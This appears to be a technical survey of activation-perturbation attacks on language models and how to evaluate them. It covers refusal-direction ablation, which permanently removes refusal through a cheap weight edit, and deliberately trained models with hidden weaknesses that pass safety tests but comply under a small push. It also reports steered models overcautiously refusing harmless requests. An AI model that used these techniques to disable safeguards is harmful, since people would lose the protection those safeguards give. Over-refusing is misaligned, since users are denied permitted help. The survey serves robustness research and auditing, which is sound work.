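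### Answer-forcing

An attack with enough freedom to change the activations can also make a model produce almost any text. Its success then shows how much control the attacker has, but is not evidence about the model's dispositions. If an attack makes a model write that Paris is in Italy, the attacker may have supplied that sentence through the perturbation, much as if they had typed it.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text an attacker can dictate in this way. By changing the activations of a single prompt token, he could fix up to about 100 tokens of output exactly. With about 1,000 tokens of other text in between, the first token's activations could still determine around eight tokens in a model with 70 million parameters. Across models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the results roughly followed the formula

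t = κ × f × a / n

In this formula, t is the maximum number of output tokens the attacker can dictate, a is the number of token positions under attack, and f is the fraction of each activation's entries the attacker can change. The same perturbation has to work on n prompts, each with its own target text. The constant κ depends on the model and was larger for models whose activations have more entries. Controlling one output token took about 16 to 25 adjustable entries.

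In the 70-million-parameter model, an attacker who could only substitute prompt tokens needed to replace about eight of them to control one token of output. An attacker who could change activations needed to alter about 1/24 of the entries for a single token. After adjusting for the number of possible values in each case, Fort found that the two attacks differed in strength by no more than a factor of two. Much of the power of activation attacks therefore seems to come from how much information an attacker can put into them.

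A universal perturbation is harder to use for forcing specific answers because it has to work on many prompts. Attacking each position of a 50-token Gemma prompt separately gives 115,200 adjustable numbers, which at Fort's rate is enough to dictate more than 4,000 tokens. A universal vector has 2,304, enough for about 90 to 140 tokens in total, or about one token per prompt across 100 prompts with unrelated targets. These figures are rough because Fort did not test Gemma, but they show why a universal vector could not contain a full set of answers. Che and colleagues made all their attacks universal for this reason, so when a model answered hazardous biology questions correctly under attack, they could attribute the answers to knowledge in the model.

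This protection is weaker when all the prompts have the same target. A universal vector would need little capacity to make every answer begin with "Sure", because it only has to encode one instruction.

A small perturbation budget also helps, because dictating a long text generally takes a larger push than changing a single choice. In the linear example, dictating 100 tokens means meeting 100 conditions. If each condition takes a push of length 6 and the pushes are all perpendicular, the combined push has length 6 × √100 = 60. A budget of 10 would allow only two of them. The directions in a real model overlap, so the numbers would be different. Casper and colleagues also clipped perturbed activations to the range they observed in ordinary ones, which reduces the risk of ending up in an irrelevant part of latent space.

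Neither precaution works well for very short answers. A yes-or-no question takes only one token to answer, so a small universal push toward "yes" will produce a false answer whenever the truth is "no". An honesty test should include questions where the same push produces a true answer, to distinguish dishonesty from a preference for one word.

### What researchers have certified

Certifying a whole language model requires proving a limit on how much its layers can amplify a perturbation. Suppose an evaluator can prove only that each of 20 layers at most doubles it. The proven limit for all 20 layers is then 2^20, or about a million, so a safe radius of 6 after those layers guarantees a safe radius of only about 0.000006 before them. The real amplification may be far smaller, but the evaluator can't rely on that without proving it. Researchers have therefore mostly certified small models or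 single components.

The calculation from the example applies directly to a linear detector, the simplest component. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for AEGIS, a system that reads a model's activations to detect malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages. AEGIS has a detector at each of several layers and raises an alarm if enough of them are triggered. If five detectors have safe radii of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 and an alarm takes three votes, a perturbation shorter than 4 at every layer can change at most two detectors, which is too few to raise an alarm. The proof does not account for a perturbation at an early layer growing before it reaches later ones. It also starts from a harmless input, so it covers false alarms but not attackers trying to avoid detection.

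Kezins and colleagues tried to certify the last step of their guardrail classifiers, which is also linear apart from a final function that turns the score into a probability. The lowest score in a box-shaped region always occurs at a corner, which the evaluator can find by choosing the end of each entry's range that lowers the score. Every box they tested contained points that the classifier would wrongly accept as harmless. Some of the known toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds for flagging them, so a box around all the known toxic texts was bound to fail.

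They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic activations and calculated that the classifier would flag 90% of the distribution for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT, an older and smaller language model. Lowering the threshold for BERT from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its percentage to 100% but reduced accuracy on a separate test set from 90% to 70.5%. These percentages are averages over a fitted distribution, so they don't limit the worst case. Neither method covers the layers that produce the activations.

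Some classifiers read a text one token at a time and update an internal state, which gives perturbations a chance to build up. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studied a small linear classifier of this kind. At each step it multiplies its state by a matrix A and adds the new token's vector multiplied by a matrix B. If an attacker can change each entry of the token vectors by up to δ, the change in any entry of the state never exceeds

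δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖)

as long as ‖A‖, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, is below 1. With δ = 0.01, ‖B‖ = 1 and ‖A‖ = 0.9, the limit is 0.1 however long the text is. With ‖A‖ = 1.1, the bound rises to about 11.6 after 50 tokens. Penalizing large values of ‖A‖ during training increased the share of toxic comments and harmless ones that Thapliyal could certify from 41% to 59%. The proof covers only this small classifier. He also built a larger detector for harmful requests, but its results are ordinary test scores, and a simpler classifier without the certificate did at least as well.

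Randomized smoothing avoids analyzing the layers at all. The evaluator runs a classifier many times with random noise and takes the most common result. If there are two possible results and a share p of the noisy runs agree, the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry and Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations. In the linear example, noise with σ = 3 would leave the score positive in 97.7% of runs, which corresponds to two standard deviations and gives R = 6, the exact distance to failure. This works even though random pushes of length 6 reveal almost nothing, because the noise is much longer, at about 166. The method estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. It also applies to the majority result over many noisy runs, not to a single run of the original model.

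*Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) applied smoothing to the latent space of image classifiers. One more interpretable type identifies named features, such as the color of a bird's wing, then uses them to choose a label. It generally had smaller certified radii than a standard classifier on a set of bird images. For models that write text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a classifier that labels each response harmful or harmless, so that a majority can be counted. Standard smoothing needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy runs per input, which is impractical for large models.

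*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to certifying the inside of a language model. It studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine how much the model draws on each token in the text. Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that attend to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues perturbed the vectors entering that layer by up to 0.0005 per entry. They could certify that one head would keep attending most to the same token on all 60 prompts tested, but could certify this for the other head on only 1.7% of them. The two heads had seemed to do the same job on ordinary prompts.

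Their results for deeper layers depend partly on sampled estimates with a safety factor, so they are not strict proofs. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while a strong attack failed to break 90.9%. In about half of the cases, the attack found no failure but the method could not rule one out. Each example took around 45 minutes.

The certified regions were also very small. They allowed perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 per entry, only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-token swap. A region of that size around a typical prompt contains no other prompt, so the inclusion argument would cover only the original prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by building regions from sets of five paraphrases in BERT-tiny, a very small model. Depending on the set, they could certify a stable focus of attention in 43% to 57% of cases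 for one head and 0% to 57% for another. These regions do contain real alternative prompts, but the certificates cover where a head attends, not whether a model refuses or tells the truth.

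## When is a limit on perturbation size meaningful?

A limit on perturbation size can be too low or too high to be informative. The regions that researchers have certified around typical prompts in language models are so small that they contain no other prompt, while an attacker allowed large enough perturbations can dictate the model's answer. To choose a limit between these extremes, an evaluator needs to know what a given size means, and published tests state sizes in several units.

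### Units and conversions

Evaluators usually cap the perturbation's length (an ℓ2 limit), its largest entry (an ℓ∞ limit), or its length as a fraction of the activation's length (a relative limit).

A vector with d entries, none larger than ε, has a length of at most ε√d. Suppose the largest entry in a prompt's activations is 40 and each activation has 3,072 entries, as in Llama 3.2 3B. A limit of 0.1% of the largest entry lets each entry change by 0.04. The longest perturbation this allows at one token is

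0.04 × √3,072 ≈ 2.2

If the evaluator perturbs all 30 tokens of a prompt, the maximum length is

0.04 × √(30 × 3,072) ≈ 12

An evaluator could therefore report the same test as having a limit of 0.04, 2.2 or 12.

However, these limits are not interchangeable. An ℓ2 limit of 12 on the whole prompt would let an attack concentrate the entire perturbation in one token, or even one entry. A proof that the model is safe against every perturbation up to an ℓ2 length of 12.2 would cover everything the per-entry limit of 0.04 allows. A proof for the per-entry limit would guarantee safety only up to an ℓ2 length of 0.04, because a longer perturbation could fall entirely on one entry and exceed the limit.

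A perturbation of the same length can also be a large change in one model and a small one in another. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports average activation lengths of about 29 in an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B and 126 in an early layer of Gemma-2-9B. A perturbation of length 10 would be 35% of the activation's length in Qwen but 8% in Gemma.

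Some models, including the Llama family, rescale activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. Changing the weights of such a model could double every vector in its residual stream without changing its answers. A small perturbation of fixed length would then have roughly half its previous effect. This is a good reason to prefer limits relative to activation size when comparing models.

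Relative limits can mislead too, because a few very large entries may account for most of an activation's length. In one layer, Zolfaghari found 99.9% of the squared length in the top 1% of entries. The remaining entries therefore form a vector only about 3% as long as the full activation, since √0.001 is about 0.03. A perturbation 6% as long as the activation, spread evenly over all entries, would be nearly twice as long as that vector. If the model uses those smaller entries to decide whether to refuse, a perturbation that seems small could overwhelm them.

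### Published budgets on one scale

In their sweep across layers, Jiang and colleagues set each limit as a percentage of the largest entry in the prompt's activations. Converting these to limits relative to an activation's length requires knowing its other entries. If the largest entry is 40 and the other 3,071 are each about 1, the activation has length 68, and the 0.1% limit allows a push of up to 3.2% of that length. If the others are each about 10, the length is 556 and the same limit allows a push of only 0.4%. One token with an extreme entry also raises the limit for every other token in the prompt.

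The table uses the first of these examples to convert the sweep.

| Test | Length of the push, relative to the activation |
|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, sweep across layers | at most 1.6% to 16%, depending on the budget |
| Jiang and colleagues, optimized attack at the targeted layer | 6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, steering along a fixed direction | 3% to 24% |
| Ayyub, Power Steering | 35% |
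| Gu and colleagues, random noise | 100% |
| Zolfaghari, steering toward or away from wrong answers | 100% to 200% |

Even on a common scale, these perturbation sizes don't account for how many tokens the evaluator perturbs or for how long. Perturbing every token position by 6% is a larger intervention than perturbing only one by 6%.

### Why random noise broke models in one study and not in another

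Gu and colleagues report that random noise made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct give unsafe answers to 94% of harmful prompts. When Jiang and colleagues added random perturbations at one layer of the same model, it complied with only 5% of harmful requests. The studies differ in the size of the noise and in how they count successes.

The noise in the Activation Steering Attack is as long as the activation itself. For any vector v with d entries, mean μ and standard deviation σ,

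‖v‖² = v₁² + … + v_d² = d(μ² + σ²)

The attack rescales the noise to the activation's mean and standard deviation, so the two vectors have the same length. If the activation's entries average close to zero, the noise is also nearly perpendicular to it. Their sum is then about 1.4 times as long as the activation and points about 45 degrees away from it. A perpendicular perturbation 6% as long as the activation turns it by only 3.4 degrees.

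Jiang and colleagues found some evidence that the size of a random push matters. They drew one random direction for each layer and added it to the activations of their altered models at several strengths. With pushes of up to 12% of the activation's length, the altered Qwen model complied with at most 3 of 24 requests at any layer. At 24%, it complied with 22 of the 24 at the worst layer, while the altered Gemma and Llama models still refused everything. One random direction per layer is limited evidence, but the Qwen result shows that doubling the size of a random push can make a model that refused nearly all requests comply with nearly all of them.

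The scoring also favors the attack in the study by Gu and colleagues, because the 94% counts success at any of the model's 28 layers. If the noise had an independent 5% chance of working at each layer, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 76%

Gu and colleagues found that a prompt vulnerable at one layer was usually vulnerable at many others, so the layers are not independent and extra attempts add less than this calculation suggests. But the judge's errors also accumulate, because one false "unsafe" verdict among 28 answers is enough to count the prompt as broken.

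Scoring does not explain the whole difference. At the most vulnerable layer, the noise still worked on 47% of prompts. Picking the worst layer after seeing the results exaggerates the rate, but not by nearly enough to explain 47%. If the true rate were 5% at every layer, the highest of 28 results on 100 prompts each would typically be about 10%.

The prompts and judges also differed. Without perturbation, Gu and colleagues scored 12% of this model's answers as unsafe, while Jiang and colleagues scored 2%. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, but the more than 16-fold difference in noise length is the most likely reason for most of the remaining gap.

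### Comparison with natural changes

Another way to judge a perturbation is to compare it with the change that a different prompt would cause. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, made this comparison for steering vectors. They gave a model ten examples of a task followed by a new query. One version of the prompt paired each input with the right output, and the other shuffled the same outputs into wrong pairs, so an English-to-Spanish prompt might match "dog" with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". The natural change is the difference between the two versions' activations at the last token.

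The researchers then built a function vector, a steering vector made from the average outputs of a few attention heads on 45 correct prompts. Using separate prompts, they chose a layer and a strength at which the vector worked well. Qwen2.5-7B's task was to change verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B's was to translate English to Spanish. Finally, they added the vector to 64 new shuffled prompts per model and measured how far it restored the model's preference for the right answer.

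| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of the natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of the steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Ratio | 77 | 26 |
| Effect of the steering vector | 54% | 82% |
| Effect of the same vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect of copying in the correct prompt's activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |

Each effect is a percentage of the improvement from a reference intervention, which copies in the correct prompt's last-token activation at the chosen layer and every later one. The reference intervention made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts.

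Limiting the push to its natural size may be too strict, because matching that size at one location doesn't match the effect of a real change in the prompt. An evaluator who used this limit would have concluded that these models could not be steered on these tasks. Yet copying in the correct prompt's own activation at one layer also did almost nothing, even though that prompt leads to the right answer. A real prompt changes many positions and layers at once. The one-layer copy left the earlier tokens' activations as the shuffled prompt had made them, so later layers could still draw on the wrong pairs.

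A natural-sized edit at one location can work if the model uses the information stored there. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. Without changing the written text, they changed this bit inside the model by adding the difference between the average activations for its two values, restricted to 16 directions. The model worked out the next state from the altered bit in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. A function vector built for the first set of rules worked in 64% of cases, but its change to the activation was 2.2 times as large and mostly outside the directions that stored the bit.

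The large vectors in the language tasks do not seem to have recreated the model's normal way of representing the task. Shih and colleagues added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into its own representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. For all 14 vectors they tested this way, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network.

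These results come from one task, layer and strength per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there, so they cannot show how often effective steering needs such large pushes. The ratios of 77 and 26 are not minimum sizes, because the comparison did not include strengths in between. The ratios also depend on what counts as a natural change. The correct and shuffled prompts contain the same words and end with the same query, so their activations may be unusually similar. Two unrelated prompts would probably differ more and give a smaller ratio. Both were base models without chat training, and neither task involved refusal or honesty. The study does show that a steering vector can work while being far larger than a relevant natural change, so evaluators should compare the size of a push with natural changes instead of assuming that an effective push is realistic.

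### The Latent Vulnerability Score

Jiang and colleagues try to account for size by dividing the damage a perturbation does by a function of its length. They call the result the Latent Vulnerability Score:

LVS(x) = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

Here y is the model's normal answer to prompt x, and y′ is its answer under the perturbation δ. S is a harmlessness score from a reward model, a separate model trained to rate text. ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation across all the prompt's tokens, and the small constant prevents division by zero. The reported score is the median over prompts.

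With the 0.1% limit at the targeted layer, the altered Gemma model scored 0.56 and the original scored 0.22. The altered Llama and Qwen models scored about three times as high as their originals, but for Qwen, the uncertainty range for the typical difference between the altered and original models on the same prompt included zero.

The score depends on the perturbation's absolute length, so it has the same problem with units as an absolute limit. It also gives longer prompts a lower score for the same damage. If a perturbation lowers harmlessness by 1.5, the score is about 1.3 at a length of 2.2, as in the one-token example above, and about 0.58 at a length of 12, as in the 30-token example.

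The logarithm stops a few very long perturbations from dominating the results, but its effect depends on scale. Increasing the length from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the denominator by more than nine, while increasing it from 10 to 100 less than doubles it. Very short perturbations can therefore produce very large scores. For example, a fall in harmlessness of 1.2 under a perturbation of length 0.05 gives a score of about 25.

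This probably explains some extreme results at the embedding layer, which converts tokens into vectors. The altered Llama model scored as high as 25.4 there, while the altered Gemma model stayed below 1. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the embeddings and advise comparing scores only within a model family.

Within a family, however, dividing by perturbation size adds little. Two models under the same limit will usually have similar denominators, which nearly cancel in the ratio of their scores. The altered Gemma model's higher score mostly means that it lost more harmlessness under the same limit, and an evaluator could report that loss directly. The formula also uses the size of the perturbation applied, which may be much larger than the smallest one that would cause a failure, so two models with equal scores could need perturbations of very different sizes to make them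 fail.

A perturbation cannot reduce the harmlessness of a model that already complies with every harmful request, so such a model scores near zero, as a perfectly robust model would. The openly harmful models in the study did score near zero. Jiang and colleagues therefore interpret the score alongside each model's normal behavior.

The reward model is another source of error. It is built on GPT-2 large, a much older model than the ones being tested. In one of Qwen's last layers, the score was zero even though a separate judge found that the model complied with 25% of requests. Jiang and colleagues say the reward model gave a score of zero there, but taking the median could produce this result on its own, because the median prompt may show no loss if only a quarter of prompts lead to failures. The researchers instead use the judge to compare attacks with random controls.

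### Calibration to text edits

Typos and synonyms offer a more familiar scale for judging a limit. Thapliyal compared the perturbation limits for his small classifier of toxic comments with the distances between its vectors for pairs of words. The pairs were typos (a word and the same word with a letter missing), synonyms, antonyms and random words. He measured distance as the largest difference in any entry of the two vectors. A limit of 0.0001 was well below the average distance for a typo. A limit of 0.001 reached the distance between the closest synonyms, and 0.005 was within the range for typical synonyms.

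The 59% certification rate was for a limit of 0.0001, which is too small to cover a typical typo. The rate fell to 26% at 0.001 and 13% at 0.002.

Thapliyal presents the comparison as a rough guide to scale. A real substitution changes one word greatly, while the limit lets every word change slightly. His distances also apply to word vectors before the classifier processes them. In a language model, changing one word also affects the activations at later positions, by amounts that vary between layers. An evaluator would have to run the original and edited prompts and measure the differences at the layer under test, much as Zhang and colleagues compared their certified regions with single-token swaps.

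A second experiment by Thapliyal shows the risk of setting a budget without this kind of check. He attacked a larger detector of harmful requests by changing the vectors for a prompt's tokens, limiting the total length of the change to 0.5. After 100 steps, the average detection score had fallen only from 3.681 to 3.675, and the detector still flagged all 20 prompts. He then tried replacing tokens, in up to ten steps, on 30 direct harmful requests. An attack that used only the detector's scores evaded it on 93% of them, and one that used gradients evaded it on all of them. Passing the first test was therefore not evidence of robustness to real edits. The 0.5 limit probably allowed a much smaller change than replacing a few tokens does, although a weak search could also have contributed to the first result.

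A perturbation limit large enough to include most synonyms may also include changes that reverse a sentence's meaning. Antonyms often appear in similar contexts, so their vectors can be close together. A model should change its answer when the meaning reverses, but the evaluator would count that change as a failure.

### Fluency and ordinary ability

An evaluator can also set the limit by increasing the push until the model stops writing sensibly. Zolfaghari shows what can happen without such a limit. For each of five models, Zolfaghari trained one version on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, and took the difference between their average activations as a "dishonesty" direction. Zolfaghari then pushed the honest version's activations along or against this direction by one or two times their length.

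Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations toward dishonesty by one activation length raised its rate of wrong answers from 53% to 80%. An equal push in the opposite direction raised it to 78%, which suggests that the pushes damaged the model generally. Most of the perturbed Llama answers that Zolfaghari inspected were repeated fragments of text. The scoring method compared each answer with a correct and an incorrect reference, so it marked even gibberish as right or wrong. For the other models, most changes were small relative to the uncertainty from using 60 questions per setting. Zolfaghari drew no conclusion about whether the direction affects honesty and suggested testing smaller pushes.

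Gu and colleagues found that noise of the same relative length did not raise perplexity in a chat version of this model. Their test differed from Zolfaghari's in several ways. For example, Zolfaghari perturbed the first layer, while Gu and colleagues averaged over all layers. Perplexity can also miss the kind of failure Zolfaghari found, because repetitive text is easy to predict. A better check would also include ordinary tasks, such as harmless questions the model normally answers correctly.

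Fluency limits also vary widely between models. Fan and colleagues found that the useful strengths for vectors from probes were more than 20 times smaller in a Llama model than in the Qwen and Gemma models they tested.

Setting each model's limit just below the point where it becomes incoherent would allow for these differences, but it could favor fragile models. A model that produces gibberish after a small perturbation would face only weak attacks, so it might appear safer than one that stays fluent under much stronger attacks.

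### Random controls as a measure of size

To compare layers or models without choosing a unit, an evaluator can divide the length at which random control perturbations start to cause failures by the length at which the attack does. If activations in one layer are ten times as long as in another, the difference affects both lengths and cancels out in the ratio.

The ratio still depends on the number of entries in an activation. In the linear example from the previous section, a typical random push has to be about √d times as long as the best attack. The ratio is therefore about 55 for activations with 3,072 entries and 45 for activations with 2,048, even if both models are equally close to failing. A weak search for attacks also lowers the ratio. So does general fragility, since a model that fails after any slight push has a ratio close to 1. Along with the ratio, an evaluator would therefore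 need to report failure rates at several sizes for both the attack and the control.

Random controls can also make a vector look more specific than it is. In the language tasks, Shih and colleagues compared each steering vector with other vectors of the same length. For Qwen, the steering vector produced 54% of the reference effect and a random vector produced 18%, which suggests that the direction mattered. But a vector built for a different task produced 67%, and two directions based on natural changes each produced about 61%. For Llama, the steering vector produced 82%, and none of the alternatives exceeded 9%.

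## What have internal perturbations revealed about refusal that prompts did not?

In 2024, researchers used internal perturbations to show that many chat models depend heavily on a single mechanism to refuse harmful requests, and that anyone who can edit the model can switch it off. Prompt tests measure how often a model refuses, but they don't show whether it uses the same mechanism to refuse requests about fraud, malware and bomb-making or a separate one for each.

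### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. At every layer, and for each formatting token after the instruction, they subtracted the mean activation for the harmless instructions from the mean for the harmful ones to get a candidate vector. For each model, they then used separate prompts to pick the vector that best turned refusal off when removed and on when added, with little other effect on behavior.

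To remove a direction, they used directional ablation. If r is a vector of length 1 and h is an activation, ablation subtracts the part of h that lies along r:

h → h − (h · r) r

Suppose the refusal direction r is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the activation h is (4, 1, 2). The product h · r is 4, so ablation subtracts (2.4, 0, 3.2) and leaves (1.6, 1, −1.2), which has no component along r. Unlike a steering vector of fixed strength, ablation has no perturbation budget, because it removes the whole component along r, however large it is. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and token position, so later layers could not restore the component.

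The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions without the intervention, but with it their refusal rates fell sharply and they wrote unsafe answers. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent by editing the weights so that no layer could write along r. This cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters and required no examples of harmful answers. Scores on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests mostly stayed within the margin of error. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

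One result does not fit the idea that a single direction controls all refusals. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, the edited Llama-2 70B complied with 63% without a system prompt but only 4% with its default one. For Qwen 72B, the system prompt made almost no difference. The Llama-2 models apparently had some other way to refuse when the system prompt told them to be safe.

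The researchers described their work as an existence proof and left open what the direction represents, which could be harm or danger instead of refusal itself. They also studied a prompt attack on Qwen 1.8B. A string of tokens that made the model comply when added to a request also suppressed the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length did not. They tested only one such string in one model.

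### More than one direction

Later work found that the refusal direction is not unique. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for directions instead of averaging activations. They optimized each direction so that removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Removing these directions did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average, so part of the earlier damage came from finding the direction by averaging.

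Wollschläger and colleagues also found whole cones of refusal directions. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basis directions with no negative weights, and every combination they sampled had to control refusal. Some of these directions might still have acted through the same mechanism. Even perpendicular directions can interact, because removing one can change how strongly later layers represent another. The researchers therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other in this way, and again found several. So even when removing one direction is enough to disable refusal, other directions may also be involved.

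Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed activation directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of requests that treat the model as a person. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more details.

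When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond their abilities. An evaluator who only added directions, without removing any, would have concluded that all 11 kinds of refusal worked the same way.

The concentration of refusal in a few directions may come from repetitive training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers have released checkpoints from several stages of training. If most refusals in the training data begin with the same word, training pushes the activations for many different harmful requests the same way. Labunets measured this with stable rank, roughly the number of directions that share the variation in a set of vectors. For the first tokens of the training refusals, it equals

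1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

Stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts with "I" and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. For the model's refusal activations, it was only about 1 to 3.

To test the explanation, Labunets trained versions of the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening tokens, and compared them once each refused about 60% of the time. Removing the refusal direction had less effect on versions trained with more varied openings. Labunets doubts that varied openings would be a complete defense. The experiment did not include attacks that remove several directions, and a model trained this way might fail against them even if it passes a test based on one direction.

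### Building a model with a hidden weakness

Ablation shows what a model's refusals depend on, but it is a large intervention that disables refusal even in models nobody considers unusually weak. In the Gemma experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model could pass normal safety tests and still fail after a small change to its activations. They built three such models, which they call "dissociated", from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B.

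Their training data included 4,000 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a compliant answer, and 1,000 harmless prompts with the original model's own answers. For each model, they fixed one vector at the middle layer, with 6% of the typical activation length, and never changed it during training. The loss had six terms:

L = L_refuse + 0.3 L_drift + 0.2 L_match + L_comply + L_normal + L_pushed

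- L_refuse rewards refusing harmful prompts when the vector is absent.
- L_drift penalizes changes from the original model's next-token probabilities.
- L_match pulls the middle-layer activations for harmful prompts toward those of an openly harmful version of the model.
- L_comply rewards the compliant answer when the vector is present.
- L_normal and L_pushed require a clear margin, so that refusal is well ahead without the vector and compliance is well ahead with it.

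The margin was 0.5 nats per token, so each token of the preferred answer was, on average, about 1.65 times as probable as each token of the other.

The researchers then tested the models as an outside auditor might. On 60 direct harmful requests, the dissociated models complied no more often than the originals. They answered harmless questions about equally well, and all six models got the same seven factual questions right. The researchers also put 15 harmful requests into simple jailbreak templates, such as asking for the information as part of a thriller. The dissociated Llama complied with five of these, while the original complied with none. The dissociated Gemma refused slightly more often than its original, and the dissociated Qwen slightly less often.

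Jiang and colleagues attribute the Llama result to sampling variation. If the two Llama models were equally vulnerable, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But 15 prompts are too few to establish that the models behaved alike, and a test with more prompts might have shown that the dissociated Llama was more vulnerable. A stronger automated prompt attack did succeed more often against it.

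The second test used a probe that read the models' activations without changing them. The researchers trained it on the original models to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, and it did so almost perfectly on both the original and dissociated versions. This is less surprising given that the probe read activations from the answer text, where a refusal and a set of harmful instructions look very different in any model.

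A different passive measurement did reveal the change. The researchers placed each activation at the last token of a harmful prompt on a scale from 0 for the original model to 1 for the openly harmful one. In the targeted layer, the dissociated models scored 0.98 to 0.99, even on prompts they then refused. By the last layer, their scores had fallen to between 0.10 and 0.41. L_match had trained them to follow this pattern, at least in the middle layers. The measurement requires the openly harmful model, but it revealed the weakness without perturbing the dissociated models.

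### Four ways to expose it

The interventions distinguished the two models much more clearly than the prompt tests or the probe did. Each cell in the table gives the original model's result, then the dissociated model's. All rows except the last show how often the model complied with harmful requests.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
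| Optimized attack | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Random control | 1%, 0% | 5%, 1% | 12%, 7% |
| Steering with the trained direction | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
| Activations copied into the original | 0%, 17% | 2%, 55% | 13%, 43% |
| Steps of harmful training to reach 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |

The optimized attack is the strongest evidence because it used no information about the trained direction. It succeeded on 54% to 86% of 100 prompts for the dissociated models and on 3% to 48% for the originals. Random perturbations of equal length never succeeded on more than 12%. An auditor could therefore find the weakness without knowing how the model was built. The 100 prompts were not training data, but the researchers also used them to choose which training checkpoint to keep, which may have raised the dissociated models' success rates.

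Steering confirms that the training worked, since it uses the direction the models had learned to respond to. Llama was vulnerable across three layers and Qwen across four, but Gemma was vulnerable only at layer 13, so an auditor who tested every fourth layer of Gemma could easily have missed it.

For the copying test, the researchers ran a harmful prompt through the dissociated model and copied its activations at the targeted layer, for the whole prompt, into the original model without adding a vector. The original then complied with 17% to 55% of requests, compared with 0% to 13% when they copied in its own activations, and its answers were almost always fluent. The same activations led to refusal in the dissociated model, so that model's later layers had probably learned to turn a harmful internal state back into a refusal, which the original's later layers had not been trained to do.

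The last row comes from an attack on the weights, in which Jiang and colleagues trained each model on harmful answers, four at a time, and checked its behavior every five steps. All three dissociated models had reached 80% compliance by the first check, after 20 examples. The gap between the dissociated and original models remained with harmful data from another source, although the dissociated Gemma then took about 13 steps and the original 20.

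Jiang and colleagues deliberately put this weakness into three small models, using one trained direction in each, and ran the steering tests on only 24 prompts. A weakness that developed through ordinary training might span several layers, take a more complicated form or require a push larger than 6%. They also did not test whether their weakness survives routine changes such as quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory.

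### The same audit on released models

Jiang and colleagues used 60 harmful requests to look for similar weaknesses in four released models with safety training. For comparison, they included Dolphin, a version of Llama without safety training. They had no harmful counterparts of the released models, so they steered each model with the difference between its average activations on harmless and harmful prompts.

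| Model | No intervention | Optimized attack | Its random control | Steering, 6% | Its random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-RR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
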